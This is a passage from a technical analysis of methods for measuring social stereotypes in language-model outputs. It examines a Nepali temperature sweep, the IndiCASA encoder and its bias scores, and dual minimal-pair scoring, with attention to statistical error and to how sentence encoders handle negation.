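Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on many tests, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of one rate. This matches the middle row. Outputs from the same model at two temperatures may be more alike than outputs from two different models, so the true error here could be lower.

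The seven completions of one prompt are not independent, since a prompt that pushes one model towards a stereotype will probably push the others too. This clustering increases the standard error. In Miller's data, a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages had a standard error 1.88 times as large once the calculation allowed for clustering. The same factor would raise the standard error of a Nepali rate from 0.8 to 1.5 points. If all seven completions of each prompt always received the same label, the sample size would effectively be the 405 prompts, and the standard error would be 2.2 points.

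Clustering affects a comparison between temperatures less, because pairing removes whatever a prompt contributes at both. It still matters if the models' labels tend to change on the same prompts. To account for both pairing and clustering, an evaluator can take the share of models with a stereotypical completion at T = 0.3 for each prompt, subtract the share at T = 1.0, and measure how much the 405 differences vary. The 1.5-point change would reach two standard errors only if the standard deviation of these differences were about 15 points or less. If one of the seven models changes its label, the prompt's share moves by 14 points, so to stay within that limit the typical prompt could gain or lose no more than about one stereotypical completion. That is possible, but nothing published shows it.

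Software can get the same answer by repeatedly resampling whole prompts at random, each with all its completions, and recalculating the difference each time. *evalci* does this for repeated answers to one question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does it for paraphrases of one question.

The mean similarity is harder to assess, because its error depends on how widely the scores vary. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the fall from 0.2225 to 0.2184 would be about 1.5 standard errors without pairing. The rise from T = 0 to T = 0.5, which creates the separate peak, would be less than half a standard error. Pairing would raise both figures, but the position of a peak only 0.0012 above its neighbour is weak evidence for any conclusion.

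More completions per prompt would help a great deal. Wang distinguishes the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to a model's varying answers to the same question, and finds that the second usually contributes more to a paired comparison. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

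None of these estimates includes the effect of the evaluator's choices. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied pipelines in which one language model grades another's text. Ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for choices such as the grading model and the wording of its prompt. The Nepali study has no grading model, but its six-token cut, word weights and threshold are similar choices, and collecting more completions does not reduce the error they introduce.

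Even a change larger than all these errors would not prove that a model's leaning had changed. Miller gives the example of a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly at T = 1 is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so its average score is 2/3. At T = 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, which is correct for three-quarters of the questions. Its score therefore rises to 3/4, although its raw scores for the words are the same. A biased completion rate can shift with temperature in the same way.

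### What the prompt and the length contribute

Even if the rate and the similarity both changed by more than chance would explain, prompt wording and completion length could account for part of the result.

Some prompts, such as "In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed", already contain the stereotype. Almost any grammatical completion of this one names something that Dalits are not allowed to do, which may be why the rate barely moved across the sweep.

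For comparison, the prompt could also come from the start of the anti-stereotypical sentence, but "In Nepal, temples welcome all castes" is only six words long, so a six-token prompt might include all of it and leave the model nothing to complete. A prompt that expresses neither the stereotype nor its opposite, such as "In Nepal, Dalits", would better test which one the model produces.

Longer completions score lower, and a short formula shows how quickly. Suppose that a completion contains every word of the reference once, along with other words that also occur once each. With plain word counts, r words in the reference and L in the completion, the cosine is

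r/(√r × √L) = √(r/L).

To exceed 0.7, L must be less than r/0.49, or about twice r. The stereotypical sentence about temples has nine words, and a completion that repeats it in full gets these scores:

| Words in the completion | Similarity to the stereotypical reference |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.30 |

The models could write up to 200 tokens. A 50-word paragraph that states the stereotype word for word and then defends it would score far below the threshold, because the extra words lower the score. TF-IDF weights would change the exact figures but not this effect. A rate of 75% under the stated rule would require three-quarters of the completions to be short near-copies of the reference, which is another reason to doubt that the rule produced that rate.

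Dilution could also explain the fall in mean similarity at high temperature. If the completions grew from 80 words to 83 but shared the same words with the reference, a mean of 0.2225 would drop to 0.2184, which matches the reported fall. Pandey and Chhetri do not report the length of the completions at each temperature, so nothing rules this out.

### What the similarity margin adds

Longer completions would lower the similarity to both references by the same proportion, because both cosines are divided by the length of the same completion vector. The similarity margin therefore shrinks as a completion gets longer, but its sign does not change, so dilution does not affect a count of which reference is closer. Shared vocabulary also moves the two similarities together, and the margin removes much of that effect.

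If the Nepali labels used no threshold, completion length would affect the mean similarity but not the rate, so the two could diverge just because the completions became longer. Comparing the rate with the average margin would be a fairer test.

Pandey and Chhetri don't quote the margin by temperature, but they do report that the mean similarity to the anti-stereotypical reference stayed between 0.1787 and 0.1825. Subtracting those two values from the stereotypical similarity gives the possible range of the margin:

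| Temperature | Smallest possible margin | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0388 | 0.0426 |
| 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.0438 |
| 1.0 | 0.0359 | 0.0397 |

The margin must be smaller at T = 1.0 than at T = 0.5, even if only slightly. The margin and the rate therefore both suggest slightly less stereotyped text at the highest temperature, whereas the study describes the two measures as disagreeing.

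A margin of about 0.04 is also hard to interpret as bias on its own, because the prompts share more words with one reference than the other. For example, an 81-word completion might repeat the six words of the temple prompt and otherwise share nothing with either reference. With plain counts, its similarity would be 0.22 to the stereotypical sentence and 0.09 to the anti-stereotypical one, which shares only "in" and "Nepal" with the prompt. The margin would be 0.13, about three times the reported average, even though the model added nothing for or against the stereotype. To judge whether 0.04 is high, an evaluator would need to know the margin for neutral continuations of the same prompts.

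### What is left of the case for two measures

The general argument still holds. A count at one threshold and an average over all scores can move in opposite directions, as they did in New York's grade 8 results. An evaluator who reports only one may miss a change that the other would show.

The Nepali sweep is not evidence that this happens to stereotypes as temperature rises. Its labels don't follow from its stated rule, its largest change in the rate could be chance, and the measures agree at the only two temperatures that have both figures. The sweep doesn't show that the measures always agree either, since exceedance curves can cross without the averages showing it.

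Pandey and Chhetri stored the prompts and completions, so they could settle much of this without querying the models again, which is no longer possible for the two retired Claude models. They could rescore the stored text to find which labelling rule gives 75% and to compute the full exceedance curve at each temperature. They could then resample whole prompts to test whether any crossing between the curves is larger than chance would produce.

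## IndiCASA: training an encoder, then counting by the nearer reference

The Nepali study measured similarity by shared words and compared it with a fixed threshold. In their IndiCASA project (October 2025), Santhosh G S and colleagues also compare completions with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical reference, but they measure similarity with an encoder they trained to tell stereotypes from anti-stereotypes. They give each completion the label of the closer reference, with no minimum similarity.

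### The training sentences

The project starts from 800 sentence pairs about Indian social groups, published in *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man excited about a big football game, and the second replaces "he" with "she".

Such pairs make poor training material on their own. An encoder could learn to separate "he" from "she" without learning that either word can appear in a stereotype, depending on the rest of the sentence. Santhosh G S and colleagues therefore had three language models write variations, 40 for each pair. Language experts removed duplicates and repaired the grammar. Social scientists then checked the sentences for cultural accuracy and discarded any that contained no clear stereotype or anti-stereotype. That left 2,575 sentences in 119 contexts,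 where a context is a situation such as the kind of home a family lives in:

| Category | Contexts | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | 23 | 244 | 254 |
| Religion | 20 | 262 | 160 |
| Gender | 37 | 462 | 391 |
| Disability | 19 | 140 | 158 |
| Socioeconomic status | 20 | 282 | 222 |
| Total | 119 | 1,390 | 1,185 |

### How little ordinary encoders separate the two classes

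To find out whether training was necessary, Santhosh G S and colleagues tested three existing encoders: BERT, its successor ModernBERT, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model built for comparing sentences. Their measure of separation is

Δsim = |μ_same − μ_opposite|.

μ_same is the average cosine between two sentences of the same class (both stereotypical or both anti-stereotypical), and μ_opposite is the average cosine between two sentences of different classes. Both averages use only pairs from the same context. If sentences about housing have an average cosine of 0.94 within a class and 0.93 across classes, Δsim is 0.01.

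Before training, Δsim was 0.0023 for BERT, 0.0031 for ModernBERT and 0.0157 for MiniLM. The paper describes all three as on the order of 0.001, which understates MiniLM's value, although its Δsim on religion was only 0.0013. Because Δsim is an absolute value, it would also be positive for an encoder that placed opposite classes slightly closer together than matching ones.

A general encoder places a stereotype and its opposite close together because they share most of their wording. "The Brahmin family lived in a luxurious mansion" and the same sentence about a Dalit family describe nearly the same scene. To recognize the first as a stereotype and the second as its opposite, a reader has to know that Indian society expects Brahmins, the priestly caste, to be well off.

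Encoders can also give high similarity to sentences that contradict each other. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), the encoder MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt about global warming. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long, almost identical sentences had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

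The problem varies by encoder. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares each sentence with a lightly altered copy and with a negated copy, then measures how much the two sets of similarities overlap. The overlap was 0.02 in one good case. It was 0.98 for an MPNet encoder on a dataset where sentence length made the task harder, so the similarity scores there barely distinguished negated copies from lightly altered ones.

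### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes an encoder so that chosen pairs of sentences move together and others move apart. Santhosh G S and colleagues used four-fifths of their sentences for training and the rest for validation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of sentences into vectors.
2. The software calculates the cosine c between the vectors of each pair.
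3. It calculates a penalty for each pair. Two sentences of the same class get a high penalty if their cosine is low, and two of opposite classes get a high penalty if it is high.
4. It adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, then repeats the process with another batch.

The penalty that worked best with MiniLM is called NT-BXent. For one pair it is

- ln(1 + exp(−c/k)), if the sentences belong to the same class
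- ln(1 + exp(−(1 − c)/k)), if they belong to opposite classes.

The constant k controls how sharply the penalty responds to the cosine. Machine learning researchers also call it a temperature, but it has nothing to do with the sampling temperature T. At k = 0.1, the penalties are:

| Cosine of the pair | Penalty if same class | Penalty if opposite classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
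| 0.1 | 0.313 | 0.0001 |

A Brahmin sentence and a Dalit sentence about the same mansion start near the top of the table's right-hand column, so training pushes them apart. NT-BXent averages the two kinds of penalty separately so that the more numerous kind doesn't dominate.

Santhosh G S and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. NT-Xent judges each matching pair against the other pairs in the batch. Triplet loss requires a sentence to be closer to one of its own class than to one of the opposite class by a set margin. Pairwise loss penalizes opposite pairs only above a fixed cosine. Δsim on the validation sentences rose in every combination:

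| Encoder | Before training | NT-Xent | NT-BXent | Triplet | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.0031 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 0.0023 | 0.425 | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.195 |
| MiniLM | 0.0157 | 0.372 | 0.445 | 0.262 | 0.178 |

They chose MiniLM with NT-BXent, whose separation had grown 28-fold.

A second test used a small classifier, trained to predict a sentence's class from its vector while the encoder's weights stayed fixed. The classifier's score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision (how many of the sentences given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the sentences that deserve the label get it).

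| Category | Original MiniLM | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Religion | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| Gender | 0.763 | 0.840 |
| Disability | 0.614 | 0.766 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Overall | 0.770 | 0.835 |

The improvement is much smaller than the rise in Δsim. The original encoder scored 0.770 although its Δsim was only 0.0157, so its vectors already contained much of the information needed to separate the classes. This information barely affected the cosine, which combines all 384 numbers in the vector, whereas a trained classifier can pick out the useful ones. Contrastive training mainly increased its effect on the cosine.

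Santhosh G S and colleagues use cosine similarity to score language models, but the rise in F1 is for the classifier, which they don't use in that scoring. They don't report how accurate the cosine rule is on the models' completions.

### Labelling by the nearer reference

In the test itself, a language model receives an IndiBias sentence with the group masked, such as "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion". The instructions tell it to fill the gap with words related to the category, here caste, and to return the whole sentence in a fixed format. The trained encoder then compares the completed sentence with the two references from IndiBias. The label is

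- stereotypical, if the completion is more similar to the stereotypical reference
- anti-stereotypical, otherwise.

A completion counts as stereotypical if its similarity margin is above zero. The Nepali study's 0.7 threshold would do little to separate stereotypical completions from others here, because completions that keep the rest of the sentence closely resemble both references.

The trained encoder is most useful when the model names a group that appears in neither reference. Suppose the references name Brahmins and Dalits, and the model writes "The Kshatriya family lived in a luxurious mansion". Kshatriyas, the warrior caste, are also stereotypically privileged. With plain word counts, the completion shares seven of its eight words with each reference, so both cosines are 7/8, and because of the tie the method counts the completion as anti-stereotypical. An encoder that has learned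 to associate Kshatriyas with wealth can break the tie correctly.

For gender, a model will often write one of the two references word for word. The cosine with that reference is then 1, and almost any encoder gives the right label. Caste and religion have many groups, so their scores depend more on the quality of the encoder.

Mistakes by the encoder tend to make a model look less biased. Suppose the rule mislabels a share e of each class. If the true share of stereotypical completions is s, the measured share is

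s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = 0.5 + (s − 0.5)(1 − 2e).

If one label in six is wrong, a true share of 0.625 is measured as 0.583, and its distance from one half shrinks by a third. Such errors could affect the comparison between categories. Santhosh G S and colleagues suggest that religion has low bias scores because developers around the world have worked on religious bias. But religion is also the category their encoder separates worst, and random labels would produce a score close to zero whatever the models wrote.

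Like the Nepali rule, this one has no label for a neutral completion such as "The happy family lived in a luxurious mansion". The encoder is little help with such sentences because the social scientists removed them from its training data.

*Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) shows what can happen when a detector is trained without neutral text. One earlier detector classified "My dog is cute" as a gender stereotype, and another did the same with "Humans eat food". The paper's dataset has two neutral labels, one for sentences that mention a social group and one for sentences that don't. The paper also defines an anti-stereotype as a generalization that society does not expect, such as the claim that football players are weak, so text without any generalization is not anti-stereotypical.

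The count also discards the size of the margin. Santhosh G S and colleagues calculated both cosines for every completion, so they could have reported the average margin alongside the count.

### Five samples, one vote

Because sampling is random, IndiCASA gave each masked sentence to the model five times, at T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.9, and kept the majority label. This makes the result more stable but hides the difference between a three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote.

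The vote also exaggerates a model's leaning. If each sample is stereotypical with probability q, the probability of at least three stereotypical samples out of five is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Chance that one sample is stereotypical | Chance that the majority is |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 |

A model that wrote a stereotypical completion 60% of the time on every prompt would therefore appear to do so 68% of the time.

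The same table shows why majority voting is poorly suited to studying temperature. If a higher temperature reduced the chance from 0.95 to 0.75, a fifth of all samples would change from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical, but the voted share would fall by only ten points. Santhosh G S and colleagues did not vary the temperature, so their results can't show whether a count and a similarity score respond differently to temperature.

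Keeping the lost information would require no extra runs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also uses five runs per question, at T = 0.2, but reports the share of runs that gave the most common answer. With two possible labels, this share is 0.6 for a three-to-two vote and 1 for a unanimous one.

### What the bias score adds and removes

The share of prompts with a stereotypical majority is a biased completion rate, which Santhosh G S and colleagues call Stereotype Probability. They convert it into a bias score by adding its distance from one half to that of the anti-stereotypical share, then multiplying by 100. On caste, Llama-3.1-8B had a stereotypical share of 0.583, so the score is

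100 × (|0.5 − 0.583| + |0.5 − 0.417|) ≈ 100 × 2 × 0.083 ≈ 16.7.

The two distances are always equal, because the shares add up to 1. The scores for all seven models are:

| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
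| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.2 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

The score doesn't show the direction of the bias. Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.7 on gender because 44.6% of its results were stereotypical, which means it leaned away from stereotypes. Three other scores in the table also come from shares below one half, but a reader can't identify them without the original shares.

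### How many prompts lie behind each score

Disability has the highest score for five of the seven models, and Santhosh G S and colleagues call it the most persistent bias. They don't state how many prompts each category has, but you can work it out from the shares. Most of the disability shares are multiples of 1/24 (0.583 is 14/24, 0.625 is 15/24, 0.708 is 17/24 and 0.750 is 18/24). DeepSeek's 0.636 fits 14/22, which suggests two missing results.

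The figures in IndiBias support this reading. Disability makes up 5.53% of the 542 pairs that Sahoo and colleagues adapted from the American dataset, or 30 pairs, and 24 is 80% of 30. Gender has 247 pairs there. Gemma-2-9B's gender score fits 135 stereotypical results out of 197, and 197 is about 80% of 247.

With 24 prompts, changing one label moves the disability score by 8.3 points. Chance alone also produces high scores, because the formula turns every deviation from one half into a positive number. A model with no leaning would score about 16 on average with 24 independent prompts, but only about 6 with 197. Phi's 18 out of 24 would be unusual for such a model, which would have about a 2% chance of a result at least that far from 12. The chance for Llama-3.1-8B's 15 out of 24 is about 31%. All seven models leaned towards the stereotype, which is some evidence of a common bias, but they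 all answered the same few prompts.

The overall score gives each category equal weight, so disability counts as much as gender despite having about an eighth as many prompts. Changing one disability label moves the overall score by 1.7 points. The two highest-scoring models, Mistral-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, differ by less than 0.1 points.

Some models also have fewer results because the software drops outputs that it can't parse. On gender, Gemma-3-1B's score fits 72 stereotypical results out of 149, and DeepSeek's fits 68 out of 131. Gemma-2-9B has 197 results, so about a quarter of Gemma-3-1B's and a third of DeepSeek's are missing. Gemma-3-1B has the lowest overall bias score, and Santhosh G S and colleagues suggest careful alignment as a possible reason. But its stereotypical share on gender could be anywhere from 37% to 61%, depending on how the 48 missing prompts would have turned out.

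They noticed that Gemma models often refused prompts that named a caste or religion. Such refusals probably don't explain most of the gaps for Gemma-3-1B, because it lost about as large a share of the prompts on gender as on religion. A model this small may have failed to follow the required format.

The paper's discussion also quotes scores that differ from those in its table of results:

| Model and category | Score in the discussion | Score in the table |
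|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, disability | 34.047 | 25.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, disability | 31.746 | 16.666 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, disability | 35.079 | 50.000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, caste | 17.142 | 5.263 |
| Gemma-3-1B, religion | 12.349 | 1.587 |

The figures in the discussion may come from an earlier run. Those in the table are more credible because they follow from the stereotypical shares printed beside them. A disability score of 34.047 would require a share of 0.670, which is impossible with 24 prompts because 16 stereotypical results give 0.667 and 17 give 0.708.

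## Choosing the opposing reference: the dual minimal pair experiment

The Nepali study and IndiCASA both check whether a completion is closer to a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical reference. The result depends partly on the anti-stereotypical reference, which researchers construct in different ways.

### Three ways to oppose a stereotype

Shejole and Bhattacharyya divide a stereotype into four parts: the group, the attribute, the relation between them (such as "are" or "hate") and the society that holds the belief. An opposing sentence can change one part or start afresh. For the stereotype "Boys are good at math", it could have

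- a different group: "Girls are good at math"
- a different attribute: "Boys are bad at math"
- entirely new wording: "Many girls win mathematics prizes".

The IndiBias pairs used in IndiCASA change the group. StereoSet, an American dataset, mostly changes the attribute. Pandey and Chhetri rewrite the sentence.

The table below gives the similarity margin of four completions under each choice of opposing reference, computed from plain word counts. A positive margin means the completion is closer to "Boys are good at math" than to the opposing reference.

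| Completion | Group changed | Attribute changed | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boys are good at math" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Girls are good at math" | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Boys are bad at math" | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Girls are bad at math" | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The first and last completions express the stereotype, and the middle two counter it. None of the three references separates them correctly. If only the group differs, the words "are good at math" contribute equally to both similarities and cancel out, so the sign of the difference depends only on whether the completion contains "boys" or "girls". If only the attribute differs, the sign depends on "good" or "bad". The rewritten sentence shares at most one word with any completion, so all four look stereotypical.

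A rewrite can also introduce a new topic. One of Pandey and Chhetri's stereotypical sentences describes a Bahun woman from Tanahun as a "ritualistic, temple-bound homemaker" (Bahuns are Nepal's hill Brahmins). In the paired sentence, she engineers bridges. The completion "A Bahun woman from Tanahun became mayor" also counters the stereotype, but it shares only its first five words with either reference. Using raw word counts and treating "temple-bound" as two words, its cosine similarity to each reference is about 0.57.

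Even when people only have to change the attribute, they often don't choose its opposite. StereoSet's crowd workers were given the name of a group and supplied a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word and an unrelated word, then wrote a sentence with a blank that each word could fill. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, looked up antonyms for each stereotypical word and its synonyms. Only 23.4% of the 895 anti-stereotypical words matched one. A dictionary misses some opposites, so the true share is probably a little higher.

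One worker paired "aggressive" with "hygienic" for Hispanic people. For football players, the most typical stereotypical word was "dumb" and the most typical anti-stereotypical word was "weak". Fraser and colleagues suggest that people think of several traits of a group at once, so the second word may counter a different trait from the first. If the references are "Football players are dumb" and "Football players are weak", the completion "Football players are smart" has a word-count cosine of 0.75 with both, although it contradicts the first.

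### Adding a second pair of sentences

The choice of opposing sentence matters even when nobody has to interpret a completion. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, gave language models fixed sentences and measured how probable each attribute was after each group. The models wrote nothing. For an attribute of n tokens, the score is

x(group, attribute) = ln P(attribute | group) / n.

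Dividing by n stops long phrases from scoring lower just because they are long. Scores are negative because probabilities are below 1, and a score closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

Many earlier studies compare two sentences that differ only in the group, known as a minimal pair. If the attribute is more probable after "Boys" than after "Girls", they conclude that the model links it with boys. Stepanova and colleagues add a second minimal pair with the opposite attribute. Their example comes from Llama-3.1-8B:

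| | Boys | Girls | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |
| Good minus bad | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.15 |

Taken alone, the first row suggests that the model links girls with being good at math, and the second suggests that it links them with being bad at math. Both phrases are more probable after "Girls", and we can't distinguish that general preference from an association with ability using either row alone.

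Subtracting one difference from the other, −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, removes the general preference. The same result is easier to see in the columns, where "good" is more probable than "bad" after "Boys" but slightly less probable after "Girls". The model therefore leans towards the usual stereotype, the opposite of what the first pair suggested.

Stepanova and colleagues tested nine models on stereotypes in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Depending on the model and language, the models preferred the same group for both an attribute and its opposite in 17% to 30% of the stereotypes. If the signs of the two differences were random and unrelated, this would happen in half of them. A single pair therefore gives some information about the direction of a bias, but it is unreliable for any particular stereotype.

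The sentences came from BiasShades, a multilingual dataset of 304 stereotypes. The method works only when the group comes first and the attribute makes sense for either group, so only 158 to 194 stereotypes per language were usable. For example, "Working women can't be good mothers" was unusable because changing "women" to "men" would also require changing "mothers".

### Signed and unsigned scores

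The sign of the +0.15 score shows which group the model links with the attribute. Averaging signed scores can hide bias. If a model links one group with one stereotyped attribute at +0.15 and the contrasting group with another at −0.15, the average is zero, the same as for a model with no associations.

For comparisons between models or languages, Stepanova and colleagues therefore propose an unsigned score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. They first turn the scores for each group into the probability of "good" when "good" and "bad" are the only options:

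q = exp(x_good) / (exp(x_good) + exp(x_bad)).

In the example, q is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, and the average, p, is 0.509. The unsigned score is the average over the groups of

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The score is zero if q is the same for every group and can't exceed 1 bit. Here it is about 0.001 bits. Typical values are small. For example, if q were 0.55 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the score would be only 0.007 bits.

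For two groups and small differences, the unsigned score is approximately

p(1 − p) × (signed score)² / (8 ln 2).

Squaring removes the sign, and it also gives strong associations extra weight. The table applies the formula to three invented models, with p = 0.5:

| Signed scores for two stereotypes | Average signed score | Average unsigned score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.15 and −0.15 | 0 | 0.001 |
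| +0.15 and +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| +0.30 and 0 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

The unsigned score can't distinguish the first model from the second, and the signed score can't distinguish the second from the third. Stepanova and colleagues recommend the unsigned score for comparing models and suggest the signed score for studying a single stereotype.

IndiCASA's bias score is also unsigned, but prompts that lean in opposite directions still cancel, because the score averages the labels over a whole category before measuring the distance from one half. Measuring the distance for each prompt first would avoid this, although random variation would then push every score above zero.

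Wording affects both of Stepanova and colleagues' scores. For most stereotypes they had several paraphrases, which they split at random into two halves, and they ranked the stereotypes by their average score in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.62 for the unsigned score and 0.63 to 0.68 for the size of the signed score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A score based on one sentence is probably even less stable than these averages over several paraphrases.

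### A similarity cutoff and a contradiction test

Two language models wrote up to 20 paraphrases for each stereotype, which were then filtered automatically. Each paraphrase had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original under LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. Stepanova and colleagues also used a separate classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another. They ran it in both directions and dropped the paraphrase if either probability exceeded 0.8. For opposite attributes, they kept only sentences for which both probabilities exceeded 0.8.

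The Nepali study also uses a cutoff of 0.7, but the number means something different there. One generated paraphrase of "Women talk a lot" is "Women chatter constantly". With plain word counts, a cutoff of 0.7 would reject this paraphrase (similarity 0.29) and accept the opposite, "Women talk a little" (0.75).

A cutoff doesn't carry over between encoders either. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but a cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), two encoders also ranked 18,785 pairs of idioms in largely the same order, but a fixed cutoff kept very different numbers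 of pairs.

Tacheny corrects this by fitting a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines into human ratings. Before the conversion, people judged 29% to 73% of the pairs accepted at 0.8 to be similar, depending on the encoder. Afterwards, the range was 79% to 86% across all six encoders. The converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, so anyone measuring stereotypes would need human ratings of stereotyped text to fit the curve.

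Labelling by the nearer reference avoids part of this problem. It compares two cosines from the same encoder, and stretching or shifting that encoder's scale doesn't change which is larger. The size of the margin still depends on the scale.

Stepanova and colleagues chose all their thresholds after inspecting the data, then checked the results with native speakers. The speakers accepted 91% to 97.5% of the paraphrases that had passed the filters, depending on the language, but they also accepted 33 of 40 paraphrases that the filters had rejected. Filters this strict do little harm when building a clean dataset, because the models can always write more sentences. But in a biased completion rate, they would leave stereotyped completions uncounted.

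Adding a contradiction test to a bias measure could catch completions such as "Dalits may enter temples", which resemble the stereotype but contradict it. It would not help with references that change the group, since "Girls are good at math" and "Boys are good at math" can both be true. The test can also interpret figures of speech too literally. Stepanova and colleagues found that the classifiers used for such tests struggle to match "Blondes are dumb" with "Blondes aren't the sharpest tools in the shed".

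### How encoders treat negation and opposites

Recent studies suggest that a high cosine from a general-purpose encoder can't replace a contradiction test. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same cosine. Across a larger set of sentences, every encoder tested gave a sentence and its negation a cosine between 0.6 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.7 would probably let most negations through.

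The encoders did better on true paraphrases, which are pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 out of 1 for similarity. They placed these pairs closer together than a sentence and its negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. These encoders therefore place a sentence about as close to its negation as to a sentence that is roughly equivalent but differs in some details.

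The same problem appears with text written by a language model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compares a model's answer with a reference answer and with the negation of that reference. The reference was almost as similar to its negation as to the model's answer.

Replacing a word with its opposite may be harder for encoders to detect than adding "not". *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) changed one element of an English sentence and tested whether encoders matched a translation of the original to the original rather than to the altered version. Encoders did best when the change was a negation and worse when it replaced a word with its antonym or swapped who did what to whom. On one dataset, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs with one changed sentence than for single sentences. The Nepali completions could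 run to 200 tokens, so they may pose the same difficulty.

These comparisons were between languages, where shared wording helps or misleads less than it does within English, so the ranking of difficulties may not carry over exactly. The ranking still complicates the choice of reference. Stepanova and colleagues had their models write "hardworking" as the opposite of "lazy", and avoid "not lazy", because language models handle negation poorly. That is sensible for measuring sentence probabilities, but "hardworking" may be harder for an encoder to distinguish from "lazy" than "not lazy" is.

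Surface wording probably explains part of the difficulty. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders, including LaBSE, on physical quantities, for which the correct distances are known. In two widely used encoders, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both have a decimal point.

Further training can make an encoder more sensitive to negation. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet on sentences together with their negated and hedged versions. In their global warming example, the cosine between a sentence and one that contradicted it fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine between the same sentence and one that agreed with it rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The average score on negation tests rose from 32 to 54, but the score on document retrieval fell from 43 to 36. A bias evaluator doesn't need the encoder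 to retrieve documents, so that loss may be acceptable.

Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in each vector that best separate paraphrases from negations. This also improved sensitivity to negation, so some of the information was probably already in the vectors, as it was in IndiCASA's encoder before training. A similar approach helped little when Opitz and Michail tried it with physical quantities, raising the average agreement with the true distances only from 33 to 36 out of 100.

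### Using four sentences to judge completions

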